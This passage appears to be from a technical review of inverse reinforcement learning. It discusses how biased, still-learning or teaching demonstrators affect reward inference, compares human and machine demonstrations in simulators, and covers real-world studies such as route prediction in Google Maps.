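| Unfinished learning | Stop training early, or let the agent update its estimates between demonstrations |
| Overlooked options | Pick the best choice from an incomplete list |
| Limited attention | Plan as if some objects were not there |

Most of these errors have an adjustable strength. If a step really succeeds 70% of the time, an agent with $n=2$ believes it succeeds 84% of the time. An agent with $n=0.1$ believes it succeeds 52% of the time, and so underestimates its control.

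### Errors that reveal more than good behaviour

Suppose a walker starts at the park gate, one step from a tea stall and five steps from the kiosk. Her walk ends wherever she stops. The kiosk is worth 10, and an observer wants to know whether the stall is worth 1 or 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, she values the kiosk at 10 × 0.9⁴, or 6.6, as she sets out. She walks past the stall in either case, so the observer cannot tell from her behaviour which value is right.

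With a discount factor of 0.7, the kiosk is worth only 2.4 to her at the gate. She stops at the stall if it is worth 4 and walks on if it is worth 1, so an observer who knows her discount factor can tell from a single walk which value is right. If she stops, an observer who assumes 0.9 and considers every possible value for the stall will conclude that it is worth more than 6.6. A machine planning for her with a discount factor of 0.9 would then choose the stall over the kiosk.

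Short-sightedness doesn't always help the observer, even one who knows about it. If the stall were worth either 5 or 8, the impatient walker would stop in both cases, and only the patient walker's choice would show which value was correct.

Chan and colleagues tested whether errors can reveal more about an agent's reward than rational behavior does, using 20 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible rewards. The learning algorithm was given the type and strength of the error and computed its belief updates exactly. With enough data, every type of error except a distorted sense of gains and losses had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did. This result compares the best setting of each error with a single rational agent, and many other settings made inference worse.

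Chan and colleagues also simulated a car merging into traffic, with four possible rewards. A driver planning seven steps ahead behaved similarly under all four, so the observer gained only 0.004 nats of information about the reward, out of a possible total of about 1.39. A driver planning three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if its reward gave enough weight to speed and otherwise merged normally, which raised the gain to 0.70. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to give short-sighted demonstrations.

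An agent that is still learning can reveal more about its preferences than one that already knows its environment. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example in which one action produces an apple and the other a banana, but the outcomes are sometimes swapped. If they are swapped half the time, an agent that knows this has no reason to prefer either action, so its choices reveal nothing about which fruit it likes. An agent that is still learning tends to repeat an action that happened to produce the fruit it likes and abandon one that didn't, which reveals its preference. In a 5-by-5 gridworld, learners revealed more than experienced agents when both chose very noisily (β = 2), but less when both were more consistent (β = 10).

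*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) adds theoretical support by proving that, for yes-or-no decisions, preferences are easier to identify when the decision problem is more uncertain. The analysis also covers people who decide suboptimally.

### Errors the observer doesn't know about

When Chan and colleagues had the observer assume Boltzmann rationality instead of the true error, inference became so poor that the observer could do better by ignoring the demonstrations. The observer often did better than under the Boltzmann assumption when it knew the type of error but not its strength, or when it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another.

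Giles and Chan simulated a learner in a gridworld with 25 possible rewards, so the true reward started with a probability of 4%. After 181 demonstrations, an observer that treated the learner as experienced had barely raised that probability. An observer that modelled the learning, but with one setting of the learning rule wrong, could still reach 20% or more over most of the range of values tested for that setting. The earliest demonstrations most misled the observer that assumed experience, which Giles and Chan take as support for letting people practise before recording them.

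These experiments used short lists of possible rewards that always included the true one, so they are weaker evidence about methods that fit a neural network as the reward.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies people who choose well among the options they consider but overlook others. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she hasn't noticed a cheaper one with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

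In the main experiment, a simulated person picked the best path across a gridworld from one list of paths, and a robot interpreted the choice as if it came from a different list. The experiment tested five kinds of mismatch between the lists, with 24 cases of each, and measured how much worse the robot did than if it had known the person's list. The median loss was zero for every kind. The worst kind had a mean loss of 2.06 and a maximum of 24.7, while no other kind compared with it exceeded 1.64. In the worst kind, only the robot's list contained the best path, and each list had paths that the other lacked. The person's choice could then be the worst path on the robot's list, and the robot would infer the opposite of what the person wanted.

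Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming that a person considered too many options. When the robot's list contained everything on the person's list and both included the best path, the mismatch even helped slightly on average. But when the person's list left out the best option, as when the peanut shopper missed the better packet, the mean loss was 0.23. They generated the lists at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. In a separate case with a more natural bias, where the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, the loss was 0.67.

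### Inferring the error along with the reward

An observer of real people won't know their errors in advance. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) gave their method a set of possible errors and let it infer which applied, together with the agent's preferences. The agent could have false beliefs about which restaurants were open, choose noisily, or discount hyperbolically. A *naive* hyperbolic agent sets out for a vegetarian café but gives in when it passes a donut shop, while a *sophisticated* one foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

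In one test, the agent ate at the donut shop twice and at the café once, after a detour. The method gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as noise.

Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54% of them judged that the agent preferred the café. With so few people, that is hard to distinguish from an even split. Another experiment gives better evidence. In it, 120 people who knew that the agent was well informed, and had seen it choose the café before, rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. Their agreement with the method shows that it explains behaviour somewhat as people do. But they were judging a simulated agent, so this is not direct evidence that people act like the method's agents.

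In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) went further by providing no list of errors. They built a neural network to resemble repeated Bellman updates and trained it to reproduce how the demonstrator turns rewards into policies. They then searched for the reward that would make the network produce the observed behaviour.

The tests used random 14-by-14 gridworlds with seven rewarding or penalising squares, and 8,000 policies from each type of demonstrator. In one version, the method had access to the rewards behind 7,000 of the policies and had to infer those behind the other 1,000. In the other, it had access to none, but started from a network trained on optimal agents. The scores are the percentage of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner earns when it plans using the inferred reward.

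| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn the error, some rewards known | Learn the error, no rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Naive hyperbolic, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |

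Learning the error did better on average than assuming a model. However, Shah and colleagues found that the network's imprecision lowered scores more than this flexibility raised them. When they replaced the network with an exact planner that assumed no bias, the score rose to 98.1% for an optimal demonstrator and was above 96% for four of the five biased demonstrators without noise. These scores are high partly because the test is easy. As they point out, an observer only has to identify the best square, and a biased demonstrator often reaches it eventually.

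Their appendix reports a more worrying result, from a test of how well each inferred planner and reward together predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves after the walls were moved. The exact planner predicted only 25.7% of them, partly because several moves are often equally good. A version of the learning method that did not start from an optimal planner predicted 72.4%, the most of any method, yet its inferred reward earned only 2.6% of the maximum. It had found a wrong reward and a wrong planner that together fitted the behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann warned could happen. With a person, predictive accuracy may be the only measure available, and using it here would have selected the much worse of the two rewards.

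*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) dropped the planner and trained a network to map behaviour directly to rewards. The network scored close to the maximum for all 12 types of demonstrator on the same benchmark. In a simulated task where a robot arm picks up an object and moves it to a goal, the network could also learn from gestures that only reached towards the goal. A policy trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward.

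The method needs examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, from the same kind of demonstrator it will later be used on. In the robot experiments, scripts supplied 100 demonstrations for each of up to 1,280 tasks, along with 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. This requirement is nearly circular for human demonstrators. Chan and colleagues point out that to collect such pairs, researchers would first have to work out people's rewards, and that a wrong assumption at that stage would go unnoticed.

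### The limits of designed errors

Simulation lets researchers vary one error at a time and attribute any change in the result to that error. They can't do this with volunteers, who make a mixture of errors, some of them unknown. The experiments are therefore good evidence that particular errors can ruin an inference, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens with people, because the researchers chose the errors and their strengths.

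Most of the simulated demonstrators also have a single error that works the same way in every state, but Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Testing errors separately may also not show their combined effect. In their experiments, the exact planner scored 98.9% when the demonstrator was underconfident, 8.7% when the demonstrator was only noisy, and 92.1% when the demonstrator had both flaws. Nobody could have predicted the combined score from the two separate ones.

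When the method assumes the correct form of the error, the test has the same weakness as the benchmarks with Boltzmann experts. Tests in which it assumes the wrong form are closer to the human case, but researchers still choose both the true error and the assumed one from their own list of errors.

### Recent simulations and language models

Newer work has made the environments more realistic. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulated drivers who plan using only some of the objects around them. Each driver weighs the benefit of noticing an object against the mental effort, and may also habitually ignore certain things, such as ice.

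A standard IRL model was first fitted to 100 recorded trips by a simulated driver who ignored ice in a small grid. The model included the true reward, and its adjustable parameters were a bonus for driving on ice, the noise level and the discount factor. The best-fitting model drove too erratically and mostly avoided one of the two ice patches that the driver had used about equally. A more flexible reward could have reproduced the behaviour, but it would have misrepresented the driver's inattention as a preference for ice.

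Banerjee and colleagues then tested their method on ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains recorded road traffic. The method recovered the attention habits of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. The reward was known, which reverses the usual IRL problem of inferring the reward from behaviour. The surrounding vehicles followed recorded human trajectories, but the driver under study was always a program. Banerjee and colleagues name validation on human behaviour as an important next step. Schwarzer and colleagues also use no human demonstrators in their main experiments.

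*GRACE* (2025), by Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, uses a language model to write reward functions as code that explains expert demonstrations. People can read and check the inferred reward, but the method does not make the demonstrator behave more like a human.

A language model could also simulate the person. It would make mistakes that nobody had specified with a formula, probably of several kinds at once. Experimenters could state a goal in its instructions and treat that as the true reward, although the model might not pursue exactly that goal. They would need recordings of people doing the same tasks to check whether the model's mistakes resembled human ones.

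## Experiments with people demonstrating in simulators

In a simulator, experimenters can replace the computed expert with a person and change nothing else. They still know the dynamics and can score the result with the programmed reward. These experiments therefore provide the most direct evidence of how human demonstrators differ from simulated ones. Most of them, however, measure how well a learner copies the person and don't examine the inferred reward.

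### The same tasks with human and machine demonstrations

Orsini and colleagues ran the largest comparison as part of their study of adversarial imitation learning. Each of their ten tasks pairs an environment with a type of demonstrator. Six tasks use environments that have only trained experts. The other four come from two environments, in which a simulated five-fingered hand opens a door or hammers in a nail. Each of these two environments has 11 demonstrations from a trained policy and 11 from a human operator.

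They drew each agent's settings at random from lists of options, including four reinforcement learning algorithms and seven ways of restraining the discriminator. For each option they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, so one unlucky combination of the other settings can't make a good option look bad. This percentile is roughly the best score to expect after trying 13 random combinations of those settings.

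On the door and hammer tasks, the best options depended on who gave the demonstrations. As before, $D$ is the discriminator's probability that a step came from the expert.

| Design choice | Trained policy demonstrates | Person demonstrates |
|---|---|---|
| Best reward formula | log D − log(1 − D), from AIRL | −log(1 − D), from the original adversarial method, GAIL |
| Best input to the discriminator | States and actions, on most tasks | States alone |
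| Regularisation (restraints that stop the discriminator memorising its examples) | Some benefit | More benefit |
| Discriminator network | Less sensitive to size | Smaller and slower-learning networks do better |

The first two rows show reversals, while the others show differences of degree. The best regularisation also differed, since limiting how sharply the discriminator's output can vary was among the best choices on all the tasks with trained experts, but a different training loss did better on the two human tasks. A method tuned on the trained experts would therefore have started with the wrong formula and inputs for the human recordings. Orsini and colleagues conclude that computed demonstrations are "not a good proxy" for human ones, but add that two environments are too few for general conclusions.

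The episode-length leak can't explain the change of formula, because the learner's episodes always last 200 steps in both environments. But the scores still measure only imitation. If the learner copied the operator perfectly, an ideal discriminator would output 0.5 at every step, and either formula would give a constant reward.

### How human recordings differ from computed ones

A simulated expert usually picks its action from the current state, without delay, and continues until the simulator stops it. Orsini and colleagues describe several ways people depart from this pattern. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) adds differences in skill and the influence of the control device, based on people steering simulated robot arms remotely. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*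 (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) shows how two people can do the same task in conflicting ways. The table's last column gives the likely consequence for an IRL method that assumes one of the standard behavioural models.

| Difference | Example | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | An operator stays idle while deciding what to do | Standing still looks valuable |
| Several habits in one state | One operator moves across the table and then down to a nut, and another moves down and then across | Pooled recordings suggest indifference, although each operator has a firm habit |
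| Dependence on the past | After a missed grasp, an operator acts differently from the same position | The change looks like noise, so preferences look weaker |
| Free choice of when to stop | An operator ends the recording when the job looks finished | Anything a learner does after that point looks wrong |
| A goal unlike the programmed reward | An operator stops just before the door is fully open, where the programmed reward is highest | A method that correctly infers the operator's goal gets a lower score |
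| Uneven skill | Less experienced operators take longer and miss grasps | Mistakes look like preferences |
| The control device | Some movements are awkward to make | Avoiding an awkward movement looks like disliking its result |

According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), experts computed by planning algorithms move more smoothly and directly than a human operator would, and those trained with reinforcement learning may find strategies that a person would never demonstrate.

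Some of what the table shows comes from the recording set-up rather than human psychology. The operator of the simulated hand could stop at will because the recording software allowed it, and a different set-up would remove that difference. Some of the hammer recordings also earn a low programmed reward. Orsini and colleagues suspect that these are failed attempts, but they couldn't easily replay them to check because the data set stores the policy's observations rather than the simulator's full state.

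### Why the best reward formula might change

Orsini and colleagues explain the reversal through what each formula makes the learner minimise. Let $p(s)$ be the share of its time that the learner spends in state $s$, and $q(s)$ the expert's share. With an ideal discriminator and episodes of equal length, the AIRL formula leads the learner to minimise the KL divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

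and the GAIL formula leads it to minimise the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each distribution with their average $m=\tfrac12(p+q)$:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p,q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\Vert\,m)$$

The KL divergence is infinite if the learner ever enters a state that the expert never visits. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, and it treats the two distributions alike. Two cases show the difference:

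| Otherwise perfect learner | KL divergence | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Spends 10% of its time somewhere the expert never goes | Infinite | 0.036 |
| Skips a place where the expert spends 10% of its time | 0.105 | 0.036 |

When the discriminator assigns a probability of only 0.001 to a state having come from the expert ($D=0.001$), the AIRL formula gives a reward of −6.9 for that step and the GAIL formula gives 0.001. As $D$ approaches zero, the AIRL reward falls without limit, while the GAIL reward approaches zero.

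With the human recordings, the learner may be unable to avoid such states. The operator chose when to end each recording, and some are longer than 200 steps, while the learner must run for exactly 200. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a bounded penalty helps because the learner cannot match the recordings exactly. A trained policy has no extra action for ending the episode, so the unbounded penalty should do less harm when the demonstrations come from one.

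They suspect that the same mismatch explains why ignoring the operator's actions helped. If the operator took 300 steps to open the door, a learner with only 200 has to make the same movement one and a half times as fast. Its hand can pass through the same positions, but its motor commands have to be different, so a discriminator that sees the commands can tell the learner from the operator however well the learner opens the door.

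This explanation is plausible but untested. A direct test would give the learner its own option to stop, or make the operator continue for exactly 200 steps. If the usual ranking of the formulas then returned, the recording software would mostly explain the reversal. If the reversal persisted, pauses or dependence on the past would be more likely causes. The experiment is good evidence that human recordings can change which method works best, but weak evidence about why.

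### Operators with different skills and habits

Mandlekar and colleagues also collected human and machine recordings of the same tasks, but tested a different family of methods. Their machine recordings came from SAC policies saved at several stages of training. One experienced operator supplied 200 human recordings per task, and six operators of varying skill supplied 50 each. They compared behaviour cloning, behaviour cloning with a memory of recent steps, and batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). BCQ is a form of reinforcement learning that works only from recordings. It receives a signal for success and learns the long-run value of the recorded actions. These are the success rates for moving a drinks can into the right bin:

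| Method | Trained policies | One experienced operator | Six operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 65% | 95% | 86% |
| Behaviour cloning with memory | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| BCQ | 75% | 89% | 63% |

BCQ performed best of the three methods on machine recordings and worst on both sets of human recordings. But the sets differ in quality as well as source. The machine recordings include poor attempts from early in training, which a method that learns values, such as BCQ, can learn to ignore.

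Mandlekar and colleagues partly addressed this with another set of recordings. One operator recorded a success and a failure from each of 100 starting positions, with the can ending up outside the bin in each failure. A method that learns values should benefit from this clear contrast, but BCQ succeeded only 45% of the time, compared with 64% for plain behaviour cloning and 70% for behaviour cloning with memory. This suggests that BCQ does poorly on human recordings even when they include obvious failures, although confirming that the human source is the cause would require a matching set of machine-made pairs.

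BCQ is given the reward, so it is not an IRL method. But some IRL methods, including that of Chen and colleagues, also estimate long-run values from recordings to infer a reward, so they could have the same difficulty. The paired recordings would make a simple test, since a reward inferred from the operator's successes should give the failures a lower score. Chen and colleagues already do a similar check on two tasks, testing whether their recovered reward separates good trajectories from bad ones.

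Adding memory improved success rates, which is some evidence that people's actions depend on the past. In the can task, memory added 4 percentage points with machine recordings and 14 with recordings from the six operators. It added only 5 with the experienced operator's recordings, but that brought success to 100%. The largest gain, from 17% to 71%, was in a longer task where two arms pass a hammer between them. That task has no machine recordings for comparison because reinforcement learning couldn't solve it.

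Mandlekar and colleagues obtained machine recordings for only two of their five simulated tasks because training failed on the other three even after substantial tuning, while people could demonstrate all five. Tests that rely on trained experts therefore tend to leave out tasks that people can do but the training algorithm can't, even though human demonstrations are especially useful for such tasks.

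The demonstrators' skill also greatly affects how well the learned policy performs. On a task that required putting a square nut on a rod, behaviour cloning succeeded 59% of the time when trained on recordings from the two best operators, and 22% of the time when trained on the same number of recordings from the two least experienced.

Combining demonstrations from different operators can lower the success rate, even when each operator is competent. Gandhi and colleagues achieved a success rate of 39% with 50 recordings of a task from one proficient operator. Adding another 50 from the same operator raised it to 54%, but adding 50 from someone else instead lowered it to 27%, although they had picked only the more efficient operators. In a task where the robot puts a hammer in a drawer, adding 5 recordings from an incompatible operator to the original 25 cut the success rate from 25% to 4%.

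The two operators reach the nut by different routes, but both put it on the peg. A single reward could therefore explain both operators' behaviour, while a policy that mixes their movements may fail. This is an argument for inferring a reward instead of copying actions. But Gandhi and colleagues tested only behaviour cloning, and an IRL method would first have to recognise the choice of route as a habit.

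Human demonstrations can be easier to learn from than synthetic ones. *SynthDemo-RL* (2026) compares the two for a robot model that acts on images and instructions. Both sets had the same number of episodes, equivalent starting conditions and the same training budget, and the synthetic set contained only successes. The model succeeded 97.7% of the time after training on the human set and 56.7% after training on the synthetic one. The movements in the two sets differed statistically, but the synthetic demonstrations were about as varied as the human ones in the only group of tasks with a reported diversity test. The model already fitted one set better than the other before this training, so its earlier training may explain part of the gap. Like Orsini and colleagues' experiment, this one shows that matching the task and the amount of data doesn't make the two sources interchangeable.

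Imitation learning researchers now routinely use recordings of human demonstrations. *Contractive Diffusion Policies* (2026), for example, uses recordings from Mandlekar and colleagues, which it describes as sometimes inconsistent and dependent on the past. Its main measure is success rate, so the operators' rewards again go unexamined.

### What similar average scores can hide

One way to make a simulated expert more like a person is to add errors until it performs about as well as people do. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, asked 20 people to drive a simulated car across a junction, balance a pole on a cart and drive round a racetrack. Their synthetic demonstrators took the best action with random noise added. At the junction, people averaged a reward of 12.3 and the synthetic demonstrators 13.1. With the pole, people averaged 30.3 and the synthetic demonstrators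 26.6. Sagheb and Losey take this as a sign that the people and the synthetic demonstrators are not entirely dissimilar, but say they don't claim that the errors have the same structure.

The structure of the errors is what matters for inferring a reward. Suppose a driver's reward for passing another car at a distance of $x$ metres is

$$10-(x-2)^2$$

so the ideal distance is 2 metres. Anna passes at 1 metre half the time and at 3 metres the other half. Ben misjudges distances and always passes at 3. Both have an average reward of 9. An observer who assumes that errors scatter evenly around the preferred distance will infer 2 metres for Anna, which is right, and 3 metres for Ben, which is wrong.

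An average also doesn't show how errors are spread over time. The synthetic demonstrators sampled a new error at each step, whereas a person who reacts late will probably be wrong for several steps in a row. The observer may then mistake a slow reaction for a deliberate manoeuvre.

Even so, the synthetic demonstrators were useful for choosing a method. Sagheb and Losey's method, Counter-BC, treats each recorded action as approximate and lets the learner pick a nearby one if that gives a simpler and more consistent policy. On average it did better than four other versions of behaviour cloning, both on the human recordings and on synthetic ones with uniform or Gaussian noise. It sometimes lost when the synthetic demonstrator was usually perfect but occasionally acted at random, because that pattern suits a rival method that favours the most common action.

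Two kinds of artificial noise correctly predicted which method would be best with people, and the third was less reliable. This counts against dismissing simulated errors altogether, but the human recordings were needed to know which noise to trust. Also, all five methods copy actions without inferring a reward.

### Inferring rewards from people's play

Hong and colleagues did infer a reward. They returned to Lunar Lander, simplified the controls and recorded 10 people playing. The only unknown was again the position of the landing pad. The players generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was away from the middle. An observer who assumed they were skilled pilots would tend to infer that the pad was closer to where they crashed than it really was.

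The "human" in the main analysis is a computed policy. Hong and colleagues pooled the recordings, trained a policy on them by behaviour cloning, and treated this policy as the true demonstrator. They then gave the observer a series of models that mixed the cloned human with a near-optimal pilot:

$$\tilde\pi_\alpha(a\mid s)=\alpha\,\pi_{\text{human}}(a\mid s)+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{optimal}}(a\mid s)$$

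As α increased, the assumed model moved closer to the cloned human and the error in the pad's position shrank. The researchers saw no sign of a small error in the model causing a large error in the reward. The same pattern appeared when they fixed the assumed model at near-optimal and moved the demonstrator from there towards the cloned human.

This is better evidence than the simulated biases because the misjudgement of gravity came from real players, not a researcher's list. But cloning removes several of the differences in the table above. The cloned policy uses only the current state, so it has no memory of a failed approach, and pooling ten people's demonstrations produces one average player. The series of models also ends with the exact true model, while a psychologist's improved model might be more accurate overall but still wrong about the actions that reveal the pad's position. Like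 their simulations, the experiment is limited by having only one unknown number.

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, keep the demonstrators separate. Their method, IRLEED, assumes that demonstrator $i$ pursues a personal version of a shared reward $r$:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)\propto\exp\big(\beta_i\,Q^{\text{soft}}_{r+\epsilon_i}(s,a)\big)$$

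Here $\epsilon_i$ is the person's deviation from the shared reward and $\beta_i$ is how consistently they act. The method infers all of these together. Without a restriction, it could set the shared reward to zero and explain each person's behaviour entirely by their deviation. To prevent this, Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise the squared size of the deviations in the version for complex tasks.

Penalizing squared deviations can lead the method to the wrong answer. Suppose the true penalty for the puddle in the park is 2, but three equally consistent walkers overestimate its depth and act as if the penalty were 2.5, 3 and 3.5. A shared penalty of 2 with deviations of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 fits their behavior perfectly, but so does a shared penalty of 3 with deviations of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The squared deviations add up to 3.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the method chooses a shared penalty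 of 3. It can remove errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that most people share, such as misjudging gravity.

Beliaev and Pedarsani tested IRLEED on human recordings of two Atari games. The table gives the average score of the learned policy, according to whose recordings it learned from:

| Source of recordings | Space Invaders | Qbert |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 768 | 8,049 |
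| People | 123 | 1,087 |
| Both | 910 | 9,336 |

The poor results from human recordings alone are weak evidence about human behaviour. The players were skilled, but their recordings came from screenshots of web browsers, which differed in colour and frame rate from the simulator in which the policy had to play. Beliaev and Pedarsani attribute the poor results to this mismatch. The results with both sources are more encouraging. Adding the human recordings improved IRLEED by 16% to 18%, but a standard IRL method gained almost nothing.

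"Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators" doesn't examine the rewards recovered in these games, because such rewards are hard to interpret. It examines recovered rewards only in a gridworld, where its method, IRLEED, removed a bias that standard IRL had absorbed into the reward. The gridworld demonstrators were simulated and followed exactly the model that IRLEED assumes.

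### Telling people the reward and recovering it

The cleanest test of an IRL method on human behaviour is to tell people what the reward is, pay them for earning it, and see whether the method can recover it from what they do. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026) describes such an experiment from 2016. Sixty people crossed a small grid to reach a goal worth 10 points, though the analysis excludes two of them because of missing data. Orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which makes eight possible reward functions. The participants knew which colours were safe and were paid 2 cents a point.

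One group played for points. The other group also knew that another person would learn from watching their path, apply that knowledge to a different grid, and add to their bonus. The first group took efficient routes. The second took detours through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met.

Ho and colleagues then ran a standard IRL algorithm on both sets of paths. It recovered the reward more accurately from people who were trying to teach, even though their detours broke its assumption that demonstrators only pursue the reward. A deliberate detour across the purple tiles reveals much more about whether they are dangerous than an efficient route along the white ones. A simulated expert trained on the points alone would not be rewarded for making that detour.

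The experiment depends on the participants caring about the points and little else. A dangerous tile cost them 4 cents, and someone in a hurry might have paid that to finish sooner. If an algorithm then inferred a smaller penalty than the one the experimenter had set, the experimenter would count this as an error even though it correctly described the person's preferences.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, used the same recordings to ask whether a robot should take it into account when people teach. They call people who only pursue the reward *literal* and people who also try to reveal it *pedagogic*. They call a robot literal or pedagogic depending on which kind of person it assumes.

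Their example is a person who may or may not be allowed to walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both take the pavement. Suppose a robot starts with even odds and sees the person on the pavement. By Bayes' rule, a robot that assumes the person is literal lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one third, while a robot that assumes the person is pedagogic lowers it to zero. If the person was literal and grass was allowed, the second robot is wrongly certain that it is forbidden. The opposite mismatch is milder. When a pedagogic person avoids forbidden grass, the first robot draws the right conclusion with too little confidence.

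Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds generally if the robot responds as well as possible to the person it assumes and people do at least as well by teaching as by not teaching. Under these conditions, a pedagogic robot with a pedagogic person does best, followed by a literal robot with a pedagogic person, a literal robot with a literal person, and finally a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

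With the real participants, last place was as predicted, but the top two were reversed. The literal robot guessed the reward slightly more often than the pedagogic one, even when people were trying to teach. The difference was not statistically significant, so the safer reading is that modelling the teaching brought no detectable benefit. This is still surprising, because Milli and Dragan used an established model from cognitive science with settings chosen to match these same participants. They found evidence that people vary in how much they teach and that this variation hurts the pedagogic robot more, which could explain the result.

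Milli and Dragan then let the robot estimate how pedagogic each person was, but this made no difference to its accuracy. They also found that a model that predicts people's actions better can infer their rewards less well. Hong and colleagues' series of models improved steadily because each one was closer to an exact model of the demonstrator. Milli and Dragan's result suggests that researchers can't count on the same improvement when they refine a model by fitting it to people's behaviour. Milli and Dragan could detect the problem only because the experimenters had set the reward.

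## Studies of people acting in the real world

Outside the laboratory, experimenters don't choose people's rewards. A commuter usually has several aims at once, such as arriving soon, saving petrol and avoiding the junction where she once had an accident. Because researchers have no true reward to compare with the one they infer, they can check whether the inferred reward predicts more behaviour of the same kind or, in a much harder test, whether it predicts what people do after something has changed.

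Real recordings also leave things out. Suppose the walker in the park wears waterproof boots on half her walks, and the recordings don't show which. In boots she doesn't mind the puddle, and in shoes her penalty for it is 2, as before. Under the maximum-entropy model, she takes the bridge on 35% of her walks in boots and 7% of her walks in shoes, or 21% overall. An observer who fits a single penalty for the puddle gets 0.7. That penalty predicts her overall rate correctly and would pass any test on further walks of the same kind. But if her boots wear out and she walks only in shoes, it still predicts 21% when the true rate has fallen to 7%.

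The dynamics are uncertain too. When a driver turns left, other drivers react, and two patients may respond differently to the same dose. Researchers have to estimate these responses, and errors in the estimates can carry over into the inferred reward.

### Predicting routes in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of this kind. Each of about 200 million road segments worldwide is a state, and each turn is an action. The demonstrations are trips people made with the app's navigation on during a two-week period. Barnes and colleagues removed trips with loops, poor location data or unusual length, trained on 110 million routes, and kept 10 million from other dates for checking.

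Their reward has 360 million parameters, nearly all of which are assigned to individual road segments, one per segment. A small neural network adds a term based on general features such as travel time, distance, road surface and speed limit. Training started from an existing hand-tuned reward that combined travel time with penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

The reported gain is 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for mopeds and other two-wheelers. It refers to exact matches, meaning trips where the highest-reward route is identical to the recorded route. The table also gives the average overlap, which is the number of segments the two routes share divided by the number that appear in either.

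| | Exact match | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Driving worldwide: fastest route | 38.9% | 65.4% |
| Driving worldwide: hand-tuned reward | 42.8% | 69.1% |
| Driving worldwide: inferred reward | 49.6% | 72.1% |
| Two-wheelers in nine cities: fastest route | 45.1% | 70.5% |
| Two-wheelers in nine cities: hand-tuned reward | 44.8% | 71.5% |
| Two-wheelers in nine cities: inferred reward | 55.6% | 75.9% |

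The gains are measured against the hand-tuned reward. For driving, exact matches rose by 6.8 percentage points, about a sixth of the starting figure. Overlap rose by only 3 points, so many of the new exact matches probably replaced routes that already nearly matched. The paper calls the result an improvement in "route quality", but the score measures agreement with what travellers did. If a traveller took a wrong turn, a route that copies the mistake counts as correct.

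This is good evidence that the inferred reward predicts routes better than the hand-tuned one. It also shows modest transfer, because one reward works for any destination, whereas a copied policy would need separate instructions for each. But the test trips use the same roads as the training trips, and a reward can predict them without capturing the travellers' reasons. For example, if a city's toll roads are the only ones with tunnels, a reward that penalises tolls and one that penalises tunnels can predict the same routes. Their predictions could differ once the city abolished the tolls.

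Some of the learned rewards clearly don't reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the method gave that segment a large bonus to cancel the map's error. If someone corrected the map and kept the reward, the bonus would make the road look too attractive. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their method inevitably learns some rewards that don't reflect what users want. They also found that rewards learned in one region did worse in others. They attribute this to local preferences, though local quirks in the map data could have the same effect.

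Travellers who use navigation often follow its advice, so the recordings probably reflect some of the old system's recommendations as well as the travellers' own choices.

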